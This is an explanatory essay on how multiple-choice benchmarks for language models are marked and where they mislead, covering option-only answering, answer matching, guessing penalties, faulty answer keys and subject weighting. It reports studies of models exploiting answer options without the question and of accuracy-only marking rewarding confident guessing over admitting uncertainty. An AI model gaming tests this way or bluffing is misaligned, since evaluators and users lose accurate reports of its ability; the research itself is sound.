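Someone who knows half the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest at random would score 62.5 percent on average. Some exams deduct marks for wrong answers to offset the gain from guessing. But few people guess blindly, and a candidate who can rule out two options has an even chance of getting that question right.

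### Reading off probabilities or writing a letter

A person taking the test marks one option. With a language model, the evaluator has to decide what counts as choosing.

One method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options. In the version that GPT-3's developers used, the evaluator puts each option after the question, or into a gap in the text, and computes the probability the model assigns to it. The most probable option counts as the answer. *LLMs Struggle with Abstract Meaning Comprehension More Than Expected* (2026) points out that the model never processes all the options together this way, so it can't compare them as a student would. Wording also affects the result. An option of five tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a total probability of about 0.03, so it ranks below a one-word option with a probability of 0.1. Evaluators can adjust for length, but the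 choice of adjustment can change which option is selected.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) lists all the options in the prompt with letters, as in "A. Lollipop", and ends the prompt with "Answer:". It then compares only the probabilities the model assigns to the letters.

The other method, used for Kelly's farm question, is to have a program find the letter in the model's written reply. This is closer to how people use chatbots, but some replies contain no usable choice. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) asked models whether a statement was true and told them to supply only a letter. One reply went through all four options, adding "The statement is false" after "No" and "The statement is true" after "Yes". The researchers classed it as bad output. Comparing letter probabilities would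 have hidden the problem, because one of the four letters always has the highest probability.

The two methods can disagree even when the reply is clear. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "The" as the first word of its reply, 0.12 to "B" and 0.10 to "C". Comparing the letter probabilities gives B, but a reply that starts with "The" may well give C as the answer. Raman and colleagues told models to write a single letter to avoid this mismatch. They also tried the prompt with a space and with a line break after "Answer:", and kept whichever gave the correct letter the higher probability, which slightly favours the models.

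### Moving the options around

A model may also tend to pick a particular letter or position regardless of the option's content. A model that can answer 60 percent of the questions and picks A for the rest would score 100 percent if every correct answer were in position A and 60 percent if every one were in position D. Testers can detect this by asking each question several times with the correct answer in a different position each time. With four options, this takes four runs, or 24 to cover every possible order. The model in this example would average 70 percent, the same as if it guessed at random on the questions it can't answer.

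Real models have such preferences. Raman and colleagues cite 2024 work by Zheng and colleagues that found selection biases when the options were reordered and led to statistical corrections for these biases.

Strong recent models seem less affected, at least on questions they find easy. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) built questions around 30 fixed target errors and varied the distractors and their positions. In one set of results, a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.98 percent with four options and 98.98 percent with 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 99.49 to 98.12 percent. Both models scored below 0.005 on the measure of excess preference for early positions. But they answered nearly every question correctly, so the test is a poor way to find out which positions they favor when they guess.

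### Reading questions without the passage

The SAT's reading section gave students a passage followed by multiple-choice questions about it. *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT* (Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues, 1990) reports two experiments in which 197 college students answered the questions without seeing the passages. They still scored well above chance. Students with higher verbal SAT scores tended to do better, and questions that were hard in the normal test tended to be hard without the passages too. Katz and colleagues concluded that performance depended substantially on things unrelated to understanding the passage.

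The Educational Testing Service studied reading questions like those planned for the revised SAT of 1994. For *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, Powers and Wilson (1993) gave the questions without their passages to verbally able students at eight secondary schools. According to Viadero (1994), in *Testing Column*, the study compared 350 of these students with 10,000 others who had taken the test with its passages. The 350 students scored better than chance but worse than the comparison group, by as much as 21 percentage points on some questions.

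Powers and Wilson also asked the students how they had answered without the passages. The most common strategies, which also worked best, were to choose answers consistent with the other questions and to reconstruct the passage's main theme from all the questions and answers. For example, if one question asks why the author admires a composer's late quartets, an option in another question that calls the author indifferent to the composer is probably wrong. These strategies require some of the same reasoning as reading, so the result is less damaging to the test than if students had picked the longest option. Most of the students still recommended reading the passages.

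Roy Freedle and Irene Kostin, who published much of their research through the Educational Testing Service, defended the SAT in *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?* (1994). They argued that students could answer many questions without the passage but probably didn't do so in a real exam. They looked for what made questions hard when students had the passage, using 46 features of the passage and 19 of the question as predictors. If students were ignoring the passages, passage features should hardly matter, but in some analyses they accounted for more than half of the variation in difficulty. Sorrells and Britton, in *An Improved Measure Of Reading Skill*, add that seven of the eight significant predictors involved the passage, including the number of words it shared with the options.

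Katz and Lautenschlager replied in *The SAT Reading Task in Question* that their more important finding was the high correlation between scores with and without the passages. According to Sorrells and Britton, Katz and Lautenschlager argued in 1995 that a wrong option should be at least as attractive as the right one when the passage is missing. Yet students preferred the right option on more than 60 percent of the items, partly because it was more plausible.

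Both sides could be right about their own evidence. Freedle and Kostin's analysis suggests that students who have a passage use it, but it doesn't show that a particular correct answer came from reading, since the student might have answered correctly without the passage.

*Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test* (Freedle and Kostin, 1996) later explained the correlation differently. Students guessed a higher percentage of answers correctly when they had more questions about the same missing passage, because they could combine clues from all of them. The correlation with normal scores also rose. Freedle and Kostin thought this was because students look for a coherent theme with or without the passage, and they judged the test probably valid.

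*Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* repeated the experiment with two parallel forms of the revised test. Students again did much better than chance without the passages, and the item analysis classified more than 60 percent of the questions as flawed.

### Options without the question

AI researchers ran into the same problem with natural language inference, a task in which a program decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018 Poliak and colleagues gave programs only the second sentence. Programs that succeed with only that sentence must be using something other than the relation between the two, such as a word that the dataset's writers tended to use in contradictions. Researchers working on images similarly asked programs questions about a picture without showing it.

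The equivalent test for multiple choice is to hide the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models only the answer options from three datasets. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model scored higher than it would have by always giving the most common answer, by as much as 33 percentage points. The researchers found no evidence that memorization alone explained this. The models could sometimes infer a relevant question from the options, much as the SAT students reconstructed a missing passage.

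In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much the options alone reveal about the correct answer. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. On several popular benchmarks, it did well on items it had not been trained on.

| Benchmark | Subject | Score from guessing | Score from options alone |
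|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | Common misconceptions | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | Everyday situations | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU | Academic and professional subjects | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level subjects | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | Questions about images | 10% | 51% |

Two of these benchmarks are corrected versions of earlier ones. In the original TruthfulQA, a program could often find the answer by picking the odd one out, so its developers cut the options to one right and one wrong. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, but the trained model scored 93 percent on it, compared with 87 percent on HellaSwag. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, compared with four in MMLU, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional distractors. Chandak and colleagues suspect that model-written distractors make the right answer easier to spot.

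These scores show how much a program can learn to extract from the options. An ordinary model extracts less in a normal test. Qwen3-4B scored 41 percent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone with the special training, and 23 percent without it.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All of them scored well above chance when shown only the answer options. GPT-5 scored 55.7 percent this way on ARC, a set of school science questions. Step-by-step reasoning significantly improved scores on the full questions in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, but options-only scores in just 15.

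The models' written reasoning gave some idea of how they answered without seeing the question. One item asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat). The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only these options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only one that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model incorrectly chose the glass bottle.

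In other cases the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the question. On ARC, the guessed question had the same meaning as the real one 83 percent of the time when the model answered correctly, and 9 percent when it answered wrongly. Working out a hidden science question and then answering it takes knowledge of science, so a model's score when it sees only the options reflects both shortcuts and skills the item was supposed to test. The written reasoning may not fully reflect how a model reached its answer, though it passed several standard checks.

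Freedle and Kostin's objection also applies here, because a model that can answer without the question may still use it when it is given. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with 820 commonsense questions selected to reveal whether models relied on the options alone. They found no such reliance in 12 models given both the question and the options, and concluded that these shortcuts alone did not explain high leaderboard positions. Those models came before the current generation, which reasons at length about the options.

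### How much the options help

The most direct test is to ask the same question with and without options. Raman and colleagues did this with 27 models on 15 benchmarks. They left out questions that make no sense without options, such as those beginning "Which of the following", and questions whose answers a program could not mark reliably.

They needed to separate help from the options from ordinary luck. If a model answers a fraction A_FT of questions correctly in free text and guesses blindly on the rest, its expected multiple-choice score is A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k. Subtracting this from its actual multiple-choice score, A_MC, gives the measure they call exploitation:

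E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

A model that scores 60 percent on free-text questions should score 70 percent on a four-option version. If it scores 90 percent, E is 0.20, or 20 more correct answers per 100 questions than expected.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and the gap was even larger for models trained to reason. One innocent explanation is that a model works out a slightly wrong answer and then picks the closest option. This accounted for only about 23 percent of the questions that reasoning models got right with options and wrong without them. OpenAI's o3 scored 77 percent with free-text answers, so options could have added at most 23 points to its score. Strict marking of free-text answers may also explain some of the gap, because it rejected numbers with unnecessary extra digits if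 those digits were wrong.

The benefit depended on when a model saw the options. Raman and colleagues also had models reason about the question alone, then showed them the options and allowed only a single letter in reply. Under these conditions, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text performance. The method doesn't work as well for most reasoning models, because they start reasoning again as soon as they see the options.

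Newer models still do worse without options on some subjects. *MRI-Eval* (2026) tested knowledge of magnetic resonance imaging and found that frontier models scored about 36 points lower when they had to write the answers, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 56 points lower. The frontier models still scored over 92 percent in free text on basic questions about image contrast. On questions about operating one manufacturer's scanners, the four models tested without options scored between 14 and 30 percent, compared with around 90 percent with options. Recognizing a setting's name in a list is much easier than recalling it, which someone operating a scanner may need to do.

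*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on 150 questions about the news on one day in April 2026. The gap between multiple-choice and free answers was about 11 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, 13 for Grok 4, 15 for GPT-5 and 22 for the older GPT-4o mini. The models ranked in roughly the same order in both formats.

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compared how well models picked the right option with how well they computed the answer in code. Models scored 20 to 39 points higher when picking, even after a correction for guessing and with a 20 percent margin of error allowed for computed answers. Faulty answer keys explained part of this gap. An audit found faults in 19 of the 67 question templates. Removing those templates raised the computed scores by 6 to 18 points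 but the multiple-choice scores by only 2 to 6, since a model can still pick the option closest to a faulty key. A gap of 12 to 27 points remained.

Options don't always make a question easier. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven models six medical cases in multiple-choice and free-text form, with the same patient, image and clinical question. In 16 of 42 comparisons, the model passed only one version. It passed only the free-text version in ten of these comparisons and only the multiple-choice version in six. On a case about the cervical spine, all seven models passed in free text, but only one picked the right option. Six cases are too few to establish how often options mislead, but they show that subtracting a fixed number of points from a multiple-choice score can't predict the free-text result.

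### Answer matching and other repairs

The simplest fix is to add distractors. Raman and colleagues found that MMLU-Pro's ten options were usually harder to exploit than MMLU's four, but reasoning models still beat chance on both without seeing the question. The audit by Balepur and colleagues also found that some of MMLU-Pro's added options were implausible and that others gave questions more than one correct answer.

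Another fix is to replace one option with "none of the above" and make it the correct answer in a quarter of four-option questions. Test takers can then no longer assume that one of the other options is correct. When Raman and colleagues hid the question, this change cut the advantage of reasoning models over others from 12.6 points to 5.3. The new option also distracted the reasoning models, which chose it 56 percent of the time, apparently treating the item as a trick question.

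Chandak and colleagues propose dropping the options and using answer matching instead. The model being tested gets only the question and writes its own answer. A second model then gets the question, that answer and the correct answer from the key, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. The second model doesn't need to be able to solve the problem, as it would if it had to judge the answer without a key.

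To compare marking methods, they used a statistic called Scott's π, which measures how far two markers agree beyond chance:

π = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the proportion of answers on which the markers agree, and P_e is the proportion expected by chance. If two markers agree on 90 percent of answers and chance would give 50 percent, π is 0.8.

One study compared each method's results with the correct marks for one model's written answers to difficult problems from the MATH benchmark, where software can check answers exactly.

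| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Comparing the probabilities of the options' text | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek v3 judging answers without a key | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters matching answers to a key | 0.97 |

Most of the disagreement in ordinary multiple choice came from questions where the model picked the right option but could not produce the answer itself.

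Answers to questions in ordinary language are harder to check, so people marked 800 model answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They often used calculators and web searches, and took more than a minute per answer. Recent models that marked the same answers agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with one another. When the answer options were removed, scores on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20 points and the ranking of models changed, with several open-weight models dropping and some commercial chat models rising.

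Answer matching, in which a second model checks free-form answers against a reference answer, cost no more than multiple choice across 17 models. Models write longer replies when they have options, because they often solve the problem first, fail to find their answer on the list and then go through the options one by one. The shorter replies without options save about as much as the second model costs.

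The larger drawback is that many exam questions are lost, because they depend on their options to show what sort of answer the examiner wants. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the questions, and those left were more often from science and mathematics. The method also doesn't suit tasks with many good answers, such as translation, unless someone can list those answers.

A model could also try to win undeserved marks with a vague answer or several answers at once. Chandak and colleagues did not test this, but *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) did, and neither trick worked. Long-winded answers often scored lower than plain ones. The choice of marker was a bigger problem. The small model Gemma-2-2B-IT gave far higher marks on GPQA Diamond than other markers did. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B consistently gave higher marks than another small model, even though Chandak and colleagues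 had found its marking close to that of humans. Benchmark developers therefore need to check each marking model against human markers before relying on it.

### Reasons to keep multiple choice

According to Chandak and colleagues, Frederick Kelly, whose reading test had the question about farm animals, later warned that such tests reduced learning to finding shortcuts. But Viadero reports that 70 percent of American statewide tests for schoolchildren were still multiple-choice in 1994.

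Multiple-choice answers cost almost nothing to mark, and everyone who applies the key gets the same result. Each question takes little time, so an exam can cover much more of a subject than a few essays can. Bleske-Rechek and colleagues cite evidence that tests with fixed options produce more agreement between markers and cover a subject better than open-ended tests do. They add that college students' scores on the two kinds of test generally correlate at above 0.5. A score on one is therefore a useful guide to a score on the other, but at exactly 0.5 the two would share only a quarter of their variance.

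Alternatives to multiple choice don't always measure something very different. Sorrells and Britton tested reading by asking people to rate how closely pairs of ideas from a passage were related, then comparing their ratings with experts'. Among 347 US Air Force recruits, this test measured much the same thing as multiple choice and was similarly reliable, though it better predicted their grades in technical school. It also requires many ratings, since a passage with just 15 ideas has 105 pairs.

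The case for multiple choice in AI is strongest when a developer only needs a rough comparison between models. In the news experiment, removing the options lowered the scores but left the models in much the same order, although the rankings on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro did change. Multiple choice also doesn't need another model to mark the answers, so there is no marker to fool. Even Chandak and colleagues therefore suggest continuing to report it alongside answer matching. If a model does well only when another model marks its answers, its results should be checked more closely.

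## Marking answers and averaging marks

Most benchmarks mark answers the way a simple school test does. A right answer earns one mark, anything else earns zero, the answer key is final, and every question counts the same.

Some benchmarks make finer distinctions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of 6,000 factual questions. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, which is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. A second model marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the model being tested replies that it isn't certain, the question counts as not attempted. On most benchmarks, every reply except "24.8" would earn zero.

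Marking software also needs a rule for replies it can't read. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) applied different rules to identical replies. On MMAD, a benchmark about defects in industrial products, Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1 percent when the software assigned every unreadable reply to one of the options, and 52.2 percent when it treated those replies as blank.

### The exam correction for guessing

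Examiners have long had a way to cancel the average gain from blind guessing. If R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong answers and k the number of options per question, the corrected score is:

S = R − W/(k − 1)

Blanks don't affect the score. Suppose a candidate takes a test of 100 four-option questions, knows 60 of the answers and guesses blindly on the other 40. On average, 10 of the guesses will be right and 30 wrong. The plain score is 70, and the corrected score is 70 − 30/3, or 60.

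The correction removes the average gain from guessing but increases the effect of luck. Each lucky guess now earns a mark and avoids a deduction, so the standard deviation due to luck rises from about 2.7 marks to 3.7. Candidates who can rule out an option also still gain on average by guessing. Someone who has narrowed four options to two gains an average of a third of a mark by picking one.

The SAT used to apply this correction. Its multiple-choice questions mostly had five options, and it deducted a quarter of a mark for each wrong answer. The College Board dropped the deduction when it redesigned the test in 2016, explaining that a simpler system would encourage students to give their best answer to every question. A deduction can also be unfair to nervous students. If two students have each ruled out two options but only one guesses, that student will score higher on average despite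 knowing no more.

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) argues that language models don't suffer from test anxiety, so AI researchers are free to use marking schemes that schools find too stressful. It tried several on 31 models, with questions from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level benchmark SuperGPQA. The exam correction left the ranking of models close to the one from plain accuracy. Simple algebra explains why it might. If a model answers all N questions, then W = N − R, and the corrected score becomes:

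S = (kR − N)/(k − 1)

When models answer every question, the corrected score rises whenever R rises, so the correction can't change their ranking. The models in the experiment could abstain but rarely did on ARC and MMLU.

Other schemes changed the ranking more. In "answer until correct", the model is told when it is wrong and tries again. On a four-option question, a correct answer earns a full mark on the first attempt, two-thirds on the second, one-third on the third and nothing on the fourth. Of the schemes tested, this one often best predicted which models people prefer on LLM Arena, a website where users vote on chatbot replies. It also takes the most computation, because each question takes several rounds.

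### Does right-or-wrong marking teach models to bluff?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) connected hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models sometimes produce, with the way exams are marked. When answers are marked only right or wrong, "I don't know" earns zero, while a guess might earn a mark. A model that guesses a birthday, for example, will be right about once in 365 attempts. Developers who choose between versions of a model by accuracy will therefore tend to favour the one that guesses when unsure. Students face the same incentive in exams, but they learn elsewhere that it is sometimes better to admit uncertainty.

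Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and stating it in the question. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected mark is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore scores higher on average than abstaining only when p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses one mark at a threshold of 50 percent, three at 75 percent, and nine at 90 percent.

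The old exam correction sets the threshold t at 1/k, the chance that a blind guess among k options is right. The penalty for a wrong answer is then (1/k)/(1 − 1/k) = 1/(k − 1). With four options, the threshold is 25 percent, so blind guessing gains nothing on average. But the correction still rewards a model for answering when it is only 30 percent sure, which would be a very low standard for medical advice.

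Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks to find out how common right-or-wrong marking was. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, rates replies to real users on a ten-point scale, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may earn fewer points than a fair answer containing factual errors. There are exceptions among other benchmarks, such as a well-known test of social bias in which the correct answer to many questions is that nobody can tell.

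OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and abstained on the rest. The older model has higher accuracy, but if each error subtracted one mark, it would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4.

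In a later version of the research, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 percent correctly and o4-mini 20.6 percent. When the instructions said that only correct answers earned credit and that the model should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and scored 21.8 percent, while o4-mini scored 20.2 percent. GPT-5-mini had therefore trailed o4-mini because of its caution. That caution was mostly justified, though, because its wrong answers rose from 20.8 to 76.7 percent when it guessed.

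The same work tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations. A model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains if they don't. The table compares accuracy under ordinary instructions with the average mark per question when the instructions set a threshold of 50 percent, so that each error loses one mark.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary use | Accuracy with the check | Average mark with penalty, ordinary use | Average mark with penalty and the check |
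|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered all four models' accuracy by the usual measure, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When errors carried a stated penalty, the check improved all four models' scores. Without it, all four scored below zero when the penalty was three or nine marks per error, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them.

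Kalai and colleagues also report small gains from the check, of one or two points, when the instructions set no penalty and told the model to guess. But they had changed the procedure for that condition. The model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained, so the gains are little evidence about abstaining.

These experiments show that scoring by accuracy rewards bluffing, but not how much bluffing it has caused. The link is most direct when developers use a benchmark for training as well as testing. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. When developers use it for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, a reply gets no reward unless it contains the right number.

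Kalai and colleagues argue mathematically that hallucinations begin when a model first learns to predict text, rather than with marking, and that they arise even if the text contains no errors. For example, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should initially hallucinate on at least about 20 percent of birthday questions. Marking could explain why later training has not eliminated hallucinations.

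### Objections to penalties, and what has changed

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering. A model may abstain when it should if a question states the penalty for a wrong answer, but still present guesses as fact in ordinary use. The three categories of right, wrong and no answer also leave out useful replies such as "probably 1987, but check".

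Any penalty also involves a judgement about how bad an error is. Jackson and colleagues subtract one mark for each wrong answer, so a model that answered nothing would score zero. Only three of the 36 models they tested scored above zero, so it would have placed fourth. In practice every model attempted at least 42 percent of the questions. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39 percent, but Claude 4.1 Opus came first overall with 36 percent because it gave far fewer wrong answers.

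Established benchmarks mostly still use their old marking. In September 2026, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* found that MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval still gave no credit for abstaining. Marking has changed mainly in newer tests and in how some organisations report results. Anthropic, for instance, has reported a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

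The November 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a widely used index that now partly penalizes wrong answers. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience accounts for 10 percent of the overall score. Another 5 percent depends on the hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and blanks. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong, and leaves 25 blank. Under these weights, answering one of the blanks would raise its expected score only if it were at least about 67 percent confident. However, the same index gives 10 percent to HLE-Diamond, a version of Humanity's Last Exam in which a wrong answer is scored no lower than a blank.

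### Mistakes in the answer key

A penalty for wrong answers also increases the effect of mistakes in the answer key. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly but the key is wrong on six of them. With right-or-wrong marking, it scores 94. If it also loses nine marks for each answer marked wrong, it scores 94 − 54, or 40.

Six in 100 is a realistic figure. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues published an audit of MMLU in which people rechecked 5,700 questions, 100 from each of its 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49 percent of MMLU's questions contained an error. In virology, 57 percent of the questions they checked had errors. Some of the faulty questions had the wrong answer in the key, and others were unclear or had several correct answers or none.

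If a perfect candidate lost the mark on every such faulty question, the highest honest score on MMLU would be about 93.5 percent. The real ceiling is probably somewhat higher, since a strong candidate can often work out what an unclear question means. Still, when two models near the top differ by one point, the higher scorer may just have happened to match the answer key on more of the faulty questions. A model could even gain an advantage by memorizing the key, including its mistakes.

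Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 very difficult questions from more than a hundred subjects, seems to have a higher error rate. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse examined its roughly 320 text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that 29 percent had answers that conflicted with published research. A later review by the exam's developers estimated the rate of expert disagreement at about 18 percent for a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and about 15 percent for the public questions as a whole. Disagreement is weaker evidence than a proven mistake, because specialists can differ about questions at the edge of their field. But the developers had selected questions that leading models got wrong, and a question with a wrong answer key easily passes that filter.

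They have since worked with outside researchers to produce HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis also cut AA-Omniscience from 6,000 questions to 3,000, partly to correct ambiguous and mistaken items. It warns that scores on the two versions are not comparable.

Tests of practical work have the same problem. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) examined benchmarks in which models repair software or carry out other tasks on a computer. On the five benchmarks with detailed public results, removing the tasks the audit flagged as faulty raised the models' average scores. Removing only the tasks with major faults still changed scores enough to affect rankings.

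Testing agencies try to catch these mistakes before a question counts. They mix new, unscored questions into real exams without telling candidates which ones they are. Statisticians then compare the answers of strong and weak candidates. If the candidates who did best on the rest of the exam mostly choose C and the key lists B, someone needs to check the key.

*Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar cycle for psychological tests. Test makers write items for a particular population, give them to a sample of it, fit a statistical model to the responses and revise the items, often several times. They typically hold back some of the data to avoid choosing items that worked only by chance. Psychometricians also check reliability across items, markers and parts of the test (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*).

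Benchmark developers could run the same kind of trial on a group of models for far less than it costs to recruit students. The results would be less informative, because many models learn from overlapping collections of text and may share the same misconception. If 30 models disagree with the answer key, that is weaker evidence against it than if 30 independent students do.

### Which subjects count most

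Even with a perfect answer key, the final percentage depends on how many questions each subject has. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU contains 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law. If every question counts equally, law has nearly six times the weight of chemistry. The students who assembled MMLU from online sources may simply have found more law questions, and there is no obvious reason to give law that much more weight when measuring a model's general ability.

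Consider two imaginary models that take only these questions.

| Model | Law | Chemistry | Average over all questions | Average of the two subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 75.6% | 65% |
| B | 70% | 90% | 72.9% | 80% |

Model A wins by almost 3 points if every question counts equally, but model B wins by 15 points if every subject does. When questions count equally, a 10-point lead in law outweighs any deficit in chemistry of less than about 58 points. A single average would also hide differences between real models. Jackson and colleagues found that the top models in the six subject areas of AA-Omniscience came from three companies.

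The plain average has a statistical advantage because a score based on 303 questions is less precise than one based on 1,763. For model A, equal weights would raise the standard error of the average from a little under 1 point to about 1.5 points. That loss of precision is modest if the purpose is to compare models across subjects, and it is no reason to give law most of the weight.

Equal weighting involves choices too. MMLU divides law into three subjects and chemistry into two, so giving each of its 57 subjects the same weight would make law count one and a half times as much as chemistry. Someone choosing a model for a law firm would reasonably want law to count for even more.

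Exam boards usually decide beforehand how much of the test each topic should take up. Artificial Analysis also sets its weights deliberately, giving knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge a quarter of its index each. FrontierCode, with 132 programming tasks, and AA-Omniscience, with 3,000 questions, each count for 15 percent, so one programming task carries as much weight as about 23 factual questions. A user with different priorities can at least see these weights and recalculate the score.

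## Question difficulty and scales of ability

Two questions can count equally toward a score and still differ greatly in difficulty. School testers try questions out on people and rank the questions by difficulty, as Ayres did with his spelling words.

Examiners use the order of difficulty to draw conclusions about questions they did not ask. A child who can spell "judgment" can almost certainly spell "me", so a teacher need not test both. In the 1940s the psychologist Louis Guttman described the ideal case, a scale on which everyone who gets a question right also gets every easier question right. Five questions marked right or wrong can produce 32 patterns of answers, but only six fit a perfect Guttman scale, one for each possible score. On such a scale, anyone who scores 3 got the three easiest questions right.

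Real candidates have lapses, make lucky guesses and learn things in different orders, so no real test is a perfect scale. But an approximate order is usually enough for an examiner to assume that people who can answer the hard questions can also do the easy things.

### What exams leave out

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued in *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People* (2015) that what people find difficult is almost the opposite of what AI programs find difficult. For example, one fourth-grade science question asks for the name of the movement of soil by wind or water. A pupil has to have learned the word "erosion", but a program could search the web for the phrase and find dozens of pages with the definition.

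Exam writers also leave out whatever everyone knows, because a question that every pupil gets right doesn't distinguish between pupils. Davis thought programs often lacked this knowledge. He proposed testing it directly, with questions such as whether it is possible to fold a watermelon, or whether a canary named Paul had any ancestors alive in 1750. In another, George accidentally pours a little bleach into his milk, and the question is whether he can drink the milk if he is careful not to swallow any of the bleach.

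Davis chose scenarios too pointless for anyone to have written about and questions that required facts from separate sources. One of his questions is about the horses of a farmer who died more than 200 years ago. A program could look up how long horses live, but it would also have to work out that the farmer's horses were alive when he owned them.

He saw little value in knowing which questions a five-year-old or a 12-year-old could answer, because he thought an AI program had no "mental age". His cautionary example was a 2013 paper called "Verbal IQ of a Four-Year Old Achieved by an AI System". The system couldn't make up a story or follow directions, but newspapers reported that it was as clever as a young child. The researchers later changed the title.

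Clark and Etzioni accepted that exams seldom ask about folding watermelons, but replied that pupils need common sense to reach less obvious answers. In one of their examples, a student puts one of two identical plants near a sunny window and the other in a dark room, and the question is what the experiment tests. To answer that it tests the plants' response to light, a program would need to know that a plant placed near a window is then near the window, and that a dark room has no light in it. In another, a student feels smooth objects in a bag without looking. The student can identify their shape by touch but not their color, which can only be seen.

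Their program Aristo did worse on questions written for older pupils, which suggested that the human order of difficulty partly carried over to machines. But this comparison was only among exam questions, while Davis was concerned with knowledge that no exam covers. A program may also answer "light" without knowing anything about windows, especially if it has trained on far more text than the programs of 2016.

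Davis's proposal included example questions but no results from people. He was fairly sure that ten-year-olds could answer the basic questions, but much less sure that high-school students would do well on the harder set.

### Games that people can solve

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs AI competitions, builds its tests around the contrast Davis described. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on that year's competition, describes every version of the foundation's benchmark as "easy for humans, hard for AI". The foundation also tests whether the benchmark is easy for humans.

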